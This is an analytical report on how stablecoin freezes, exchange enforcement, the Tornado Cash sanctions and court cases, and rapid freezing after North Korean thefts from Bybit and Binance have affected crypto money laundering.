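Issuers can freeze stablecoins because each stablecoin runs on a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that records how many tokens each address owns. The issuer can program the contract to refuse transfers from a particular address. A thief would still have the secret key but could no longer use it to move the tokens. Some issuers can also "burn" tokens, removing them permanently from circulation, and issue the same number to somebody else. US courts fairly often order issuers to burn tokens and reissue them to a wallet that the government controls, which can allow victims to get their money back.

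Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze them. A stablecoin issuer can therefore stop a thief only if it freezes the stolen coins before the thief swaps them for ether.

Congress passed the GENIUS Act in July 2025. From 18 January 2027, issuers licensed under it must be able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions. They must also obey any "lawful order" to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of their tokens. Agencies are filling in the details through several separate rules, of which the most relevant here is the FinCEN and OFAC proposal of April 2026.

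The proposal would require a stablecoin issuer to investigate its direct customers and report their suspicious transactions. These customers are mostly a small number of large institutions, such as exchanges, which pass the tokens on to the public. The issuer would have no such duty towards people who trade its tokens among themselves, but its duty to block and freeze would cover them too. FinCEN and OFAC reason that most crime involving stablecoins happens among these other users, so a freezing duty limited to direct customers would achieve little.

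An issuer would therefore have to freeze the tokens of people it has never had to identify. This is easy when a court order names an address, but sanctions are harder to comply with because liability is strict and the duty covers listed people, not just listed addresses. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, thinks the proposal could be read as requiring issuers to check whether the people behind transactions are under sanctions, and doubts that they could do so when the address isn't on OFAC's list. FinCEN says the technical requirement wouldn't oblige issuers to decide for themselves whether a transaction is illegal, but they would still be strictly liable under OFAC's rules.

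An issuer that knowingly failed to keep an effective sanctions programme would face a penalty of up to $100,000 a day, and "knowingly" includes cases where the issuer should have known. No earlier federal law had explicitly required a US company to have a sanctions programme, so companies could be fined for breaking sanctions but not for lacking a programme.

Other agencies have taken a similar view. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in June that regulators had provisionally rejected as unfeasible a "global" duty for issuers to identify every holder. In August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges, which do know their customers (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*).

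The bank regulator's final rule on stablecoins, issued on 21 October 2026, left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). FinCEN and OFAC proposed that rule in April, and it would take effect 12 months after they finalise it. Since the public could comment until 9 June 2026, the detailed duties would apply no earlier than mid-2027, months after the GENIUS Act itself takes effect.

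Foreign issuers are the largest gap. The Act requires them to be technically able to obey lawful orders, but the April proposal is written for issuers formed in the United States. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, is based in El Salvador, though it does freeze tokens at the request of US authorities.

### Two guilty pleas, a takedown and a blacklisting

Binance pleaded guilty on 21 November 2023 to operating without basic safeguards against money laundering. The US government said Binance accounts had handled more than $250 million in transactions for Hydra, a Russian darknet market. The company agreed to pay about $4.3 billion, keep proper customer records, report suspicious activity and accept two outside monitors. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, resigned as chief executive, paid a $50 million fine and received a four-month prison sentence. President Trump pardoned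 him in October 2025.

OKX, another of the largest exchanges, pleaded guilty on 24 February 2025 to running an illegal money-transmitting business. It agreed to pay more than $500 million and to hire a compliance consultant.

These companies wanted to keep doing business with Americans, or at least stay on good terms with the US government, so prosecutors could make them promise to change. The Russian exchange Garantex had much less to lose. OFAC listed it in April 2022, and it kept trading for almost three years. A US indictment of two of its operators alleges that it held operating funds in stablecoins from early 2023 and moved them to a new wallet every day to avoid detection by tracing companies.

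A joint operation stopped Garantex in March 2025. US, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites and servers, and Tether blocked stablecoins in its wallets. OFAC listed the exchange again that August, saying it had processed over $100 million in transactions linked to illicit activity since 2019. OFAC also listed Grinex, which had taken over Garantex's customers. The move to Grinex is an example of displacement, in which illicit activity shifts to a less controlled route when one closes.

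Chinese crime gangs used Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, to launder money from scams. On 1 May 2025 the US agency FinCEN declared Huione a "primary money laundering concern" and proposed to cut it off from the US financial system. It made the decision final on 14 October. The measure bars US financial institutions from giving Huione access to dollar banking, directly or through foreign banks, but doesn't fine the company or take its money.

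### What enforcement changed

Enforcement may have made large exchanges less attractive to criminals. Chainalysis has reported that criminals now send a smaller share of their money directly to exchanges than in 2021 and 2022. But direct transfers are the easiest to spot, and a launderer who first moves the money through a few other wallets, or swaps it for another cryptocurrency, can still use the same exchange without appearing in that statistic.

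*The Coin Laundry*, a November 2025 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), provides the best evidence against a large improvement. Its reporters traced payments in Tether's stablecoin from three addresses in a Huione financial report to more than 35,000 deposit addresses at Binance and OKX. Binance accounts received at least $408 million from Huione between July 2024 and July 2025, when the monitors were already in place. OKX accounts received at least $226 million after the company's guilty plea.

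About $65 million of the OKX money arrived in the nine weeks between the plea and FinCEN's finding in May, or roughly $1 million a day. More than $161 million arrived after the finding, or about $2 million a day if the count stops in July 2025, as it does for Binance. The finding was a public warning from the US government, but it apparently didn't slow the flow.

Not every Huione customer was a criminal, so the totals measure money from a suspect company, not proven criminal proceeds. FinCEN's finding was only a proposal until October and didn't make the payments illegal before then. ICIJ gives no comparable figure from before the pleas, so its data can't show whether the flow was once larger. The totals are minimums, though, because ICIJ looked at only three addresses and one token. The payments also came directly from a known sender, which should be the easiest case for a compliance department.

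Binance replied that it can't block deposits, that it investigates users who deal with Huione, and that it takes "appropriate action" if it finds illegal activity. It didn't give details when asked whether it had frozen funds or closed accounts. An exchange can't stop people from sending coins to an address, but it decides whether to credit a deposit to the customer and whether to let the customer withdraw it.

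OKX said it had restricted relevant accounts even before FinCEN's finding and had put one of the three Huione addresses under closer monitoring. It suspended all dealings with Huione after the finding became final in October, when it had already received ICIJ's questions. The case of Carrissa Weber, a Canadian who lost more than $25,000 to a job scam, suggests that monitoring can achieve very little. Most of her money went to two OKX accounts. OKX put them under enhanced monitoring in November 2024 but did not freeze them until October 2025, about two months after ICIJ asked about them.

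North Korea's launderers present a harder problem. After the Bybit theft in February 2025, they sent much of the stolen ether through THORChain, a service that swaps one cryptocurrency for another without identifying its users. In ten days, five Binance deposit addresses received more than $900 million in ether from THORChain, according to ChainArgos, a tracing company working with ICIJ. Nobody has shown that the thieves controlled those accounts. The ether had probably changed hands in the swap, and THORChain said the account holders were traders who couldn't have known where it came from.

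John Griffin, a finance professor at the University of Texas, told ICIJ that most exchanges treat money as clean once it has been through a swap. Jonathan Reiter, the head of ChainArgos, thought even a bad screening tool would have flagged the Binance deposits. Both can be right, because an exchange would struggle to prove that a given trader's ether was tainted, but a sudden $900 million from the service that was laundering the proceeds of a famous theft was reason enough to hold the deposits and ask about them. Binance didn't directly answer ICIJ's questions about the spike and pointed to its compliance staff of more than 1,280.

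Some exchanges don't seem to have met even that standard. A Russian who specialised in moving cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme still had an active account at HTX, another large exchange, in August 2025. HTX didn't respond to ICIJ.

More than a dozen former compliance workers described departments that couldn't keep up. One who had worked at OKX said staff were expected to handle each alert within a few minutes. Alessio Della Santa, who worked at Binance until September 2024, recalled investigating cases worth $2 or $3 without access to customers' home addresses. Exchanges earn money from trading fees, so they lose revenue when they turn a customer away, and they also have to pay for compliance. A credible threat of prosecution can outweigh those costs, but the threat from the United States weakened in 2025, when the Justice Department disbanded its crypto crime unit and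 said it would no longer pursue platforms for what their users did. It did continue the OKX case.

### Sharing alerts

Exchanges can also warn one another. US law lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering, and FinCEN encourages them to do so, but sharing it by email is slow.

TRM Labs launched the Beacon Network in August 2025 to help exchanges freeze crime-linked funds faster. Vetted investigators flag an address linked to a crime, and TRM's software follows the coins as they move. When any reach a participating exchange, the exchange gets an alert and can hold them before the customer withdraws. Members include Coinbase and Binance.

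If an address is flagged by mistake, an alert could lead several exchanges to hold an innocent person's money. Members also have to act on the alerts they receive. After a fresh theft, a few minutes' warning could let an exchange freeze the money before it is moved. A warning would have helped much less with Huione, because OKX was already monitoring one of the company's addresses before May 2025 and kept accepting its money for months.

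## What did the Tornado Cash sanctions achieve?

The controls described so far all need a company to carry them out. The mixer Tornado Cash runs on software that no company controls, so when OFAC sanctioned it on 8 August 2022, it was unclear how much effect the sanctions would have. Most ordinary users left, but many hackers kept using it. A court later ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers.

### How the mixer works

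Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that pool people's coins. Each pool takes deposits of a single size (0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether on Ethereum), so nobody can match a deposit to a withdrawal by its amount.

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) describe how deposits and withdrawals work in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*. The user's computer picks a random secret and calculates a number from it, called a commitment, which doesn't reveal the secret. The user sends the coins and the commitment to the contract, which adds the commitment to a public list. To withdraw, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that they know the secret behind an unspent commitment on the list, without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof and pays the coins to an address the user chooses.

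A relayer can submit the withdrawal for the user and pay the network's fee in return for a small share of the withdrawal. The relayer sees the proof but can't tell which deposit it belongs to.

As with any mixer, the privacy Tornado Cash provides depends on how many people use it. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed staff report, points out that if 1,000 people have each put one ether into a pool, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing who made a particular withdrawal.

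In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the main contracts. Since then nobody has been able to alter them or shut them down without changing Ethereum itself. Holders of the TORN token vote on other matters, such as how the project spends its money.

### Why the listing was new

OFAC had already sanctioned a mixer, Blender.io, in May 2022. Blender's operators held customers' bitcoin, and customers had to trust them to return it. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) found no transactions with Blender's listed addresses after the sanctions. Treasury later sanctioned Sinbad.io, a mixer that some in the industry believed to be Blender's successor.

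When OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, it put smart contract addresses on its sanctions list for the first time, including the addresses of some contracts that nobody could administer. It later clarified that the sanctions covered only the copies of the open-source code that the Tornado Cash organisation had deployed, not the code itself.

OFAC said criminals had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The $7 billion appears to be the mixer's total volume. *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports deposits of 3.49 million ether before the listing, worth about $6.9 billion at the exchange rate implied by the paper's other figures. *zkMixer* (2025), which proposes a mixer with built-in checks against money laundering, puts the share of deposits linked to illicit activity at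 more than 25%. A large majority of the money may therefore have had no known link to crime, and the Lazarus money was roughly a fifteenth of the total.

### How far use fell

The studies agree that use fell sharply, but their figures depend on the periods they compare.

| Study | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Wahrstätter and colleagues | Ethereum, within two months of the listing | Deposits and withdrawals down 84% |
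| Brownworth and colleagues | Ethereum, weekly averages before the listing and from then to December 2023 | Deposits down from 1,184 to 307 a week, withdrawals from 1,093 to 341 |
| Liu and colleagues | Ethereum, 966 days before the listing and 957 days after | Ether deposited down 71%, ether withdrawn down 67% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, within about a month of the listing | Transactions down more than 90% on each |

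The long-run averages show smaller falls partly because the "before" figure includes the mixer's quiet early months. Use also recovered somewhat after the first shock.

None of these comparisons has a proper control group. Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that they would have liked to compare Tornado Cash with a similar mixer that wasn't under sanctions. The heavy fall in crypto prices in 2022 could have reduced use anyway, but it doesn't explain why use collapsed in the week of the announcement. The price of TORN reached a local peak the day before the announcement, then fell about 60% within days, which suggests that investors hadn't expected the listing.

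On the day of the sanctions announcement, 230 addresses withdrew 48,900 ether from Tornado Cash, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022), though the number of people or organisations may have been smaller. Over the following eight weeks, 487 addresses made deposits, and only 75 of them had used the mixer before. The others may have belonged to new users or to existing users with new addresses.

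Estimates of how much money stayed in the pools differ. Brownworth and colleagues found that the three smaller ether pools held more on average after the listing than before it, and concluded that the mixer remained viable. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months. Liu and colleagues' figures imply a fall of about a third, from about 221,000 ether in the listed Tornado Cash addresses on the day of the listing to 144,000 when the sanctions ended. Their separate counts of deposits and withdrawals imply a similar loss, so this is probably the best estimate of the three.

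Most of the value was in the 100-ether pool, which shrank while the smaller pools recovered. Someone with a few ether could still hide among a decent number of users, but anyone with thousands had fewer people to hide among.

### Why people stopped using software that still worked

The contracts kept running throughout the sanctions, but the services most people used to reach them were disrupted. The main website went offline. GitHub temporarily removed the developers' code, which made it harder for others to put up a replacement site. Some exchanges blocked transactions with the listed addresses, and major wallet apps disabled access or displayed warnings. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze all the USDC in the mixer.

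A technically able user could get around most of this by using the contracts directly, and hackers are more likely than most to have the skills. But Circle's own contract enforced the USDC freeze, so the depositors couldn't move that money by any route.

Use of Tornado Cash also fell by more than 90% on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, two blockchains with weaker ties to the United States. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that the same wallet software serves these blockchains and Ethereum, so restrictions added to comply with US law affected all three. They also think some people did not want to be associated with Tornado Cash.

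### Did the network refuse the transactions?

A blockchain transaction takes effect only when somebody puts it into a block, so the companies that assemble blocks could in principle have cut off Tornado Cash completely.

When OFAC announced the sanctions, "miners" were responsible for choosing which transactions went into Ethereum's blocks. Ethermine, the mining group that processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, went from producing about 203 blocks a day that contained them to about 21. The number fell by 50% to 65% for other large miners, which is roughly what one would expect if they had changed nothing and had fewer such transactions to process.

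Since Ethereum changed its system in September 2022, several kinds of company have come to handle most blocks. A builder chooses the transactions, a relay passes the finished block along, and a proposer, chosen at random from the network's validators, adds it to the chain. Any of them can avoid Tornado Cash transactions. Proposers can't see what is in a block before accepting it, but they know who built it and can choose relays that promise to filter out those transactions.

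Wahrstätter and colleagues found that companies refusing Tornado Cash transactions helped produce at least 46% of blocks over the next two months. A refused transaction could still go through, because it stays in the queue until a willing builder or proposer picks it up. The average wait for a Tornado Cash transaction rose 85%, from 15.8 seconds in August 2022 to 29.3 seconds in November.

The delay was short because a transaction excluded from one block can still enter a later one. If a share *p* of blocks exclude a transaction, and each block is independent of the last, the transaction waits 1/(1 − *p*) blocks on average. With *p* at 46%, that is 1.85 blocks instead of one, or 85% longer. The exact match with the measured delay is partly luck, because Ethereum's new system slowed down other transactions too, but the formula gives a good sense of scale. Even if 90% of blocks excluded a transaction,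 it would wait about ten blocks on average, or two minutes at Ethereum's rate of one block every 12 seconds.

A majority of validators could do much more by refusing to build on any block that contained a banned transaction. Wahrstätter and colleagues proved that no blockchain of this kind can resist censorship once more than half of its validators do this. Brownworth and colleagues saw no attempt at such a refusal on Ethereum.

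Relays that promised to follow OFAC's list handled more than 80% of relayed blocks at first but only about 45% by March 2023, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023). All of these relays let through some prohibited transactions. Flashbots, the largest relay, took two days to update its filter after OFAC added addresses on 8 November 2022.

On 17 August 2023 a federal court in Texas made the law clearer by upholding the sanctions. Within weeks, Brownworth and colleagues found, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Among the large builders, one company, Titan Builder, then handled nearly all of these transactions. The share of blocks containing them fell by only 0.18 percentage points across all builders, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Excluding Titan and one smaller builder,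 it fell by 0.79 points. So most of the transactions that other builders turned away went to those two.

Titan built about a tenth of all blocks, which by the same formula means a wait of around two minutes. Ethereum stayed open to these transactions largely because of this one company.

Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the builders and proposers who kept accepting Tornado Cash transactions did so for philosophical reasons. Their evidence is that blocks with these transactions carried fees 15% to 23% lower than other blocks. I don't think this evidence is conclusive. A builder decides whether to add one more transaction to a block, and that transaction's fee could be worth having even if the block pays less than average. Some builders and proposers are also outside the United States and may not have thought the sanctions applied to them.

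Proposers barely reacted to the ruling. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a New York Fed blog post on the same research, reports that the two largest, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while a few others never did.

The filters also covered only direct dealings with the mixer. Liu and colleagues measured how often three builders that followed the sanctions handled coins one step after they left the mixer. One of these, rsync-builder, produced 10.81% of all blocks and 10.83% of blocks with transactions from addresses whose entire balance came from Tornado Cash. It therefore treated coins like any others once they had moved to an unlisted address. The other two builders showed a similar pattern.

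### Hackers and everybody else

Hackers were much less likely to be deterred. Liu and colleagues studied 80 attacks on Ethereum from a public database kept by the security company BlockSec, each causing losses of more than $100,000. Victims got their money back in nine cases, and attackers had kept the coins without laundering them in 11. Attackers laundered the coins in the other 60 cases, and in 47 of these (78%) they mainly used Tornado Cash, even though it was under sanctions at the time.

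Attackers also used Tornado Cash to fund their attacks. An attacker needs some ether to pay fees before stealing anything, and in 35 of the 71 attacks where the stolen money wasn't returned, that ether came from Tornado Cash.

These figures cover all attackers, most of whom may not have been North Korean. There is no comparable figure from before August 2022, so we can't rule out that the sanctions drove some hackers away. The 78% shows only that most attackers who laundered money on Ethereum still found the mixer usable.

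Fewer ordinary users should still make a hacker easier to trace. On 8 August 2024, two years after the listing, the thief behind an attack on the Nomad bridge deposited 14,509 ether in Tornado Cash. Everyone else combined deposited about 72 that day. An investigator watching for large withdrawals soon afterwards would have had an obvious suspect. But a withdrawal could come from any unspent deposit, including old ones, so well over 100,000 ether from earlier users still helped hide the thief.

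North Korea relied on Tornado Cash before the sanctions. Its Lazarus hacking group stole more than $600 million from a blockchain project called Ronin in early 2022 and sent much of it through the mixer. The tracing company Elliptic reported that Lazarus then moved to another mixer, Sinbad, and returned to Tornado Cash in March 2024, after the authorities had seized Sinbad's website. On 21 March, the thief behind the Heco bridge attack, which Elliptic attributes to Lazarus, deposited 11,200 ether, about 77% of that day's deposits into the ether pools. The sanctions may therefore have moved North Korea's laundering to another mixer until that one closed.

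By 2025 the mixer was also too small to hide North Korea's largest thefts. The Bybit thieves took about 400,000 ether, nearly three times what the mixer held a month later, so their deposits would have made up most of any pool they used. They sent much of it through the swapping service THORChain instead. The sanctions probably contributed to this by shrinking the pools, but even the 221,000 ether the mixer held in August 2022 would have been too little to hide a theft of that size well.

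Lawful users had more to lose from the sanctions. Anyone with USDC in the mixer lost access to it, whatever its origin. People who wanted to keep their salary or donations off a public ledger lost the most popular tool for doing so, unless they were willing to use it without a website and explain why to their exchange afterwards.

The sanctions also affected people who had never used the mixer. In the two days after the listing, unknown pranksters or protesters sent tiny amounts from Tornado Cash to addresses belonging to exchanges, the Ethereum Foundation and ordinary users, a practice called dusting. Liu and colleagues calculate that 12 ether of dust tainted addresses holding at least 9 million ether. Some services, including the website of Aave, a large lending program, automatically blocked any address that had received money from the mixer. These blocks applied the poison rule for counting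 stolen coins to real customers. A service that looked at what share of an address's money came from the mixer would have ignored the dust.

### *Van Loon* and the delisting

In September 2022 six Ethereum users sued the Treasury, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. One had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without exposing the rest of his finances. They argued that OFAC had no authority to sanction software that nobody owned.

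The sanctions rested mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The government therefore had to show that Tornado Cash was a foreign entity, that the smart contracts were property, and that the entity had an interest in them.

Treasury argued that the founders, developers and holders of the TORN token together formed an organisation. It said the smart contracts were property, which OFAC's regulations define to include contracts and services of any kind. It also said the organisation had an interest in them because it stood to profit when people used the mixer, through arrangements that tied relayers' business to the token. The Texas court accepted this in August 2023. The court compared a smart contract to a vending machine, which makes an offer to anyone who puts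 money in, though no human is there to make the deal.

In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. It reasoned that property is something a person can own, that owning something means being able to keep others from using it, and that nobody can keep others from using the unchangeable Tornado Cash contracts. The court noted that North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money even with the sanctions in force. It also found that the contracts weren't agreements, since there was nobody on the other side, and that they were more accurately described as tools used in providing a service than as a service. It concluded that the contracts "are not the 'property' of a foreign national or entity", as quoted in *zkMixer*, and that OFAC had overstepped its authority.

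The judges accepted that the government's worries about North Korea were legitimate, but said it was up to Congress to update a 1977 law. Their ruling covered only the contracts that nobody could change, so it didn't stop OFAC from sanctioning software that somebody controls or the people behind a mixer.

Treasury's strongest argument is practical. The sanctions plainly affected a real activity, and if the definition of property depends on whether anyone can switch a program off, developers have a reason to give up that ability. The Fifth Circuit in effect answered that a law about blocking property doesn't automatically cover every harmful thing foreigners use. I find the court's reading of the statute more convincing, though Treasury's argument shows why Congress might want to change it.

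Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It said it had used its discretion after reviewing the "novel legal and policy issues" involved, and that it remained concerned about North Korean hacking. It also argued that the delisting made the lawsuit moot. The Texas court disagreed, and in April 2025 it declared the listing unlawful and barred Treasury from enforcing it.

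Use of Tornado Cash barely recovered in the three months after the sanctions were lifted. Cristodaro and colleagues followed the three blockchains until 19 June 2025 and found no substantial rebound in transactions, balances or new users. But that is a short time, and one of the developers was still awaiting trial. A mixer would also be slow to recover because it provides less privacy when fewer people use it, so the first users to return get the least.

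### The developers in court

The government could also prosecute the people behind the mixer. In August 2023 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged two of its founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. A Dutch court convicted a third developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed.

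Storm was tried in the summer of 2025. Prosecutors argued that the founders had run a business, paying for the website, profiting from TORN and continuing when they knew that Lazarus was using the mixer. The defence argued that Storm had written privacy software for general use, had never held anyone's coins and couldn't have stopped the hackers. In August the jury convicted him on the unlicensed-business charge, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. It couldn't agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges.

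Prosecutors intend to retry Storm on those two charges, and the retrial is set for 26 April 2027. The judge has not yet ruled on Storm's motion for acquittal.

Storm's case depends on whether people can be money transmitters without ever controlling the money. Roman Sterlingov's case didn't raise that question, because Bitcoin Fog took custody of its customers' bitcoin and its operator could hardly deny moving their money. If Storm's conviction stands, it would mean that people who never control the money can be money transmitters, at least when they also run the website and profit from it. That would give prosecutors considerable power over the developers of services that OFAC cannot sanction under *Van Loon*, but it wouldn't give them a way to shut down the software.

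### The abandoned mixer rule

FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects suspicious-activity reports, tried a third approach in October 2023, when it proposed to declare international crypto mixing a "primary money laundering concern", the label it later gave to Huione Group. The proposal would have required US banks and exchanges to record and report any transaction they knew or suspected involved a foreign mixer.

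This proposal would have avoided the problem in *Van Loon*, because the duty fell on companies that the government can regulate and didn't depend on anyone owning the mixer. It would also have given investigators many reports about lawful users who only wanted privacy. FinCEN has since withdrawn the proposal. The general duties of US exchanges still apply, but no federal rule singles out mixers.

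### The wallet behind the Binance theft

The mixer came up again in October 2026. According to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), the attacker's operational wallet on Ethereum had been funded through Tornado Cash. That wallet submitted the authorisations used to empty one of the exchange's wallets. Like the FBI, Chainalysis blames TraderTraitor.

The delisting doesn't by itself explain why the attacker used Tornado Cash, since about half the attackers in Liu and colleagues' sample also funded themselves through it while the sanctions were in force. The wallet's funding confirms that the mixer can still hide where an attacker's starting money came from, but it doesn't show where the stolen billions went.

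Preparing an attack like this takes far less ether than laundering its proceeds. An attacker may need only enough to pay transaction fees, and a single withdrawal from one of the smaller pools could cover that. The smaller pools recovered best after the sanctions, and even with far fewer users they could have hidden a withdrawal of that size.

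## How much have these measures cost North Korea's hackers?

The thieves lost about 3% of the Bybit haul to freezes in 2025 and about 44% of the Binance haul in 2026. But roughly $3.6 billion of the Binance money escaped the freezes, more than twice the $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit. The thieves also lose money on rushed trades and give up whatever share their launderers keep.

### Bybit and KelpDAO

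The Bybit thieves took about 400,000 ether in February 2025. No issuer could block the ether, so investigators could stop it only if it passed through a company willing to hold it. Little of it did, and much went through the swapping service THORChain instead. Elliptic puts the frozen share at about 3%, or around $45 million.

In April 2026 the same group stole about $292 million from another crypto company, KelpDAO, according to the FBI. Part of that money was on Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's Security Council, a small elected committee that can change the network's software in an emergency, used this power to freeze the stolen funds it could reach.

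A small committee can therefore freeze ether on a network that gives it the power to override the normal rules. Ethereum itself has no such committee, and Arbitrum's could do nothing about coins that were already elsewhere.

### The first hour at Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves emptied Binance's hot wallets, the internet-connected wallets it uses to pay customers' withdrawals. Chainalysis saw the first transfers at about 4:20 p.m. Eastern Time. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which draws on work by TRM Labs, says the theft began at 4:05 p.m. and that most of the money left wallets on ten blockchains within about 20 minutes.

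On Ethereum, the attacker used signed authorisations that let a Binance wallet run the attacker's code, and then emptied it. On other blockchains, the funds seem to have left in ordinary signed transfers. The signatures were valid in both cases, so the blockchains processed the payments as normal.

Binance first blamed an engineer's compromised laptop, then said it had found "additional points of breach". Its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attacker had destroyed tools and traces. Greig reports that the exchange replaced the stolen coins from its reserves and reopened deposits and withdrawals on 1 November. North Korea denies any involvement.

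Unlike the Bybit theft, the Binance theft included billions of dollars in stablecoins, which their issuers could freeze. The thieves evidently knew this. According to Chainalysis, they quickly moved $500 million of stablecoins into a wallet to swap them for coins that have no issuer. In nearly 20 minutes, they swapped $325 million of the stablecoins for $285 million of ether. Ten minutes later, they scattered the remaining $175 million among other wallets. The issuers had begun freezing stablecoins by 5:14 p.m.

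The thieves lost $40 million, or 12.3%, on the swap. On a decentralised exchange, traders usually swap against a pool of coins, and a program raises the price of ether as the pool runs short of it. Somebody who sells $325 million in 20 minutes therefore gets a worse and worse price, and the people on the other side of the trade keep the difference. The swap was still a good deal for the thieves, because the stablecoins would have been worthless to them within the hour.

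The thieves were converting about $16 million a minute. At that pace, they would have needed another two and a half hours to swap the roughly $2.4 billion in stablecoins that issuers eventually froze, and at steadily worse prices. The freezes were fast enough to catch most of the money.

Novaknown reports that Tether froze 971.1 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main sweep and that Circle froze 823 million three minutes later. Together, the freezes stopped about $1.8 billion, or 28% of everything stolen. On Chainalysis's timeline, the first freezes came 54 minutes after the first transfer, or 69 minutes if the theft began at 4:05. The US Secret Service says it helped freeze funds "within minutes of the hack", which is consistent with the 37-minute figure if the phrase is read loosely.

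### Reconciling the totals

Published figures for the frozen money run from $1.1 billion to about $3 billion, largely because they count different things.

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts what stablecoin issuers and the Arbitrum Security Council froze in the first day. White (2026), in *It's always North Korea*, adds freezes by other crypto services. Reiner (2026), in *Binance hack*, reports a figure from Elliptic that is three weeks more recent. The Justice Department (2026) announced on 12 November that a court had authorised it to seize or restrain part of the money. On 23 November, its *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gave a new overall total.

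| Date in 2026 | Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | TRM Labs | Nearly $2.7 billion | Freezes by stablecoin issuers and the Arbitrum council |
| 30 October | White | About $3 billion | $2.4 billion in stablecoins and $600 million frozen by other services |
| 12 November | Justice Department | Over $1.2 billion | Court-authorised seizure and restraint |
| 20 November | Elliptic | About $2.85 billion | All frozen or seized funds |
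| 23 November | Justice Department | Over $1.1 billion | Forfeiture lawsuit |
| 23 November | Justice Department | Over $2.9 billion | All funds frozen, seized or returned with US help |

Stone (2026) points out in *Binance Hack Money* that the court-authorised $1.2 billion was already part of the frozen money. The $1.1 billion in the forfeiture lawsuit comes from the same assets. Adding the three announced amounts together would count some of the money more than once, giving a total of about $5 billion and suggesting that the thieves had lost most of what they stole.

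The overall totals agree fairly well. The analytics firms put the theft at between $6.36 billion and $6.43 billion, so the frozen share is between 42% and 47%, and the thieves kept between $3.4 billion and $3.7 billion. Elliptic's estimate of $2.85 billion frozen out of $6.43 billion stolen works out to 44%. In the Justice Department's announcement, a senior official rounded the share up, saying his division had immediately halted "about half" of the theft.

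The total has also barely changed since the first day. White put it at about $3 billion on 30 October, and the Justice Department put it at just over $2.9 billion more than three weeks after that. Almost all the successful freezing happened within about a day.

The FBI's public alert came after that, on 31 October. It listed addresses the thieves had used and asked the industry to block transactions "with or derived from" them. Greig reports Elliptic's finding that the thieves were moving funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, or about 3,500 wallets a day, so any published list of addresses would be out of date before most exchanges had loaded it. Elliptic warned that a wallet that passes a check today could receive stolen money a few hours later. The list still gives investigators a starting point for tracing, but an exchange that only checks deposits against it will miss most later transfers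 of the stolen money.

### Frozen money is not always recovered money

A freeze can cost the hackers money without returning it to Binance. White separates the $2.4 billion in stablecoins, which Tether and Circle can destroy and reissue to Binance, from the roughly $600 million that other services froze. A bridge can pause a transfer, and the people running a network can refuse to process payments from an address, but the coins usually stay in a wallet whose key only the thief has. Returning them would require changing the network's rules afterwards, which may be impossible, so Binance could lose more than North Korea gains.

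Court proceedings are moving quickly by the usual standards. The forfeiture lawsuit came 11 days after the department announced the seizure, and it asks a court to transfer ownership of the $1.1 billion to the US government. As of 16 November, according to Stone, nobody had received any money back and there was no date for returning it.

Binance has also gone to court. *Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that the courts of Abu Dhabi's financial free zone granted Binance a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion, the size of its claim, and that Binance served notice of the order on about 26,000 wallet addresses through the blockchain. The order can't stop bitcoin from being moved, but an exchange or broker that later receives coins from one of those wallets will find it harder to say it didn't know.

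### Why Binance went better than Bybit

Most of the improvement from 3% to 44% comes from what the thieves happened to steal.

The Binance theft allows an unusually clean comparison between stablecoins and other coins, because the same thieves took both on the same afternoon. Issuers froze about $2.4 billion of the stablecoins, and Chainalysis describes $325 million that escaped through swaps. If no other stablecoins escaped, issuers froze about 88% of them. The other coins were worth about $3.7 billion. Even if all of White's remaining $600 million was in those coins, only about 16% of their value was frozen.

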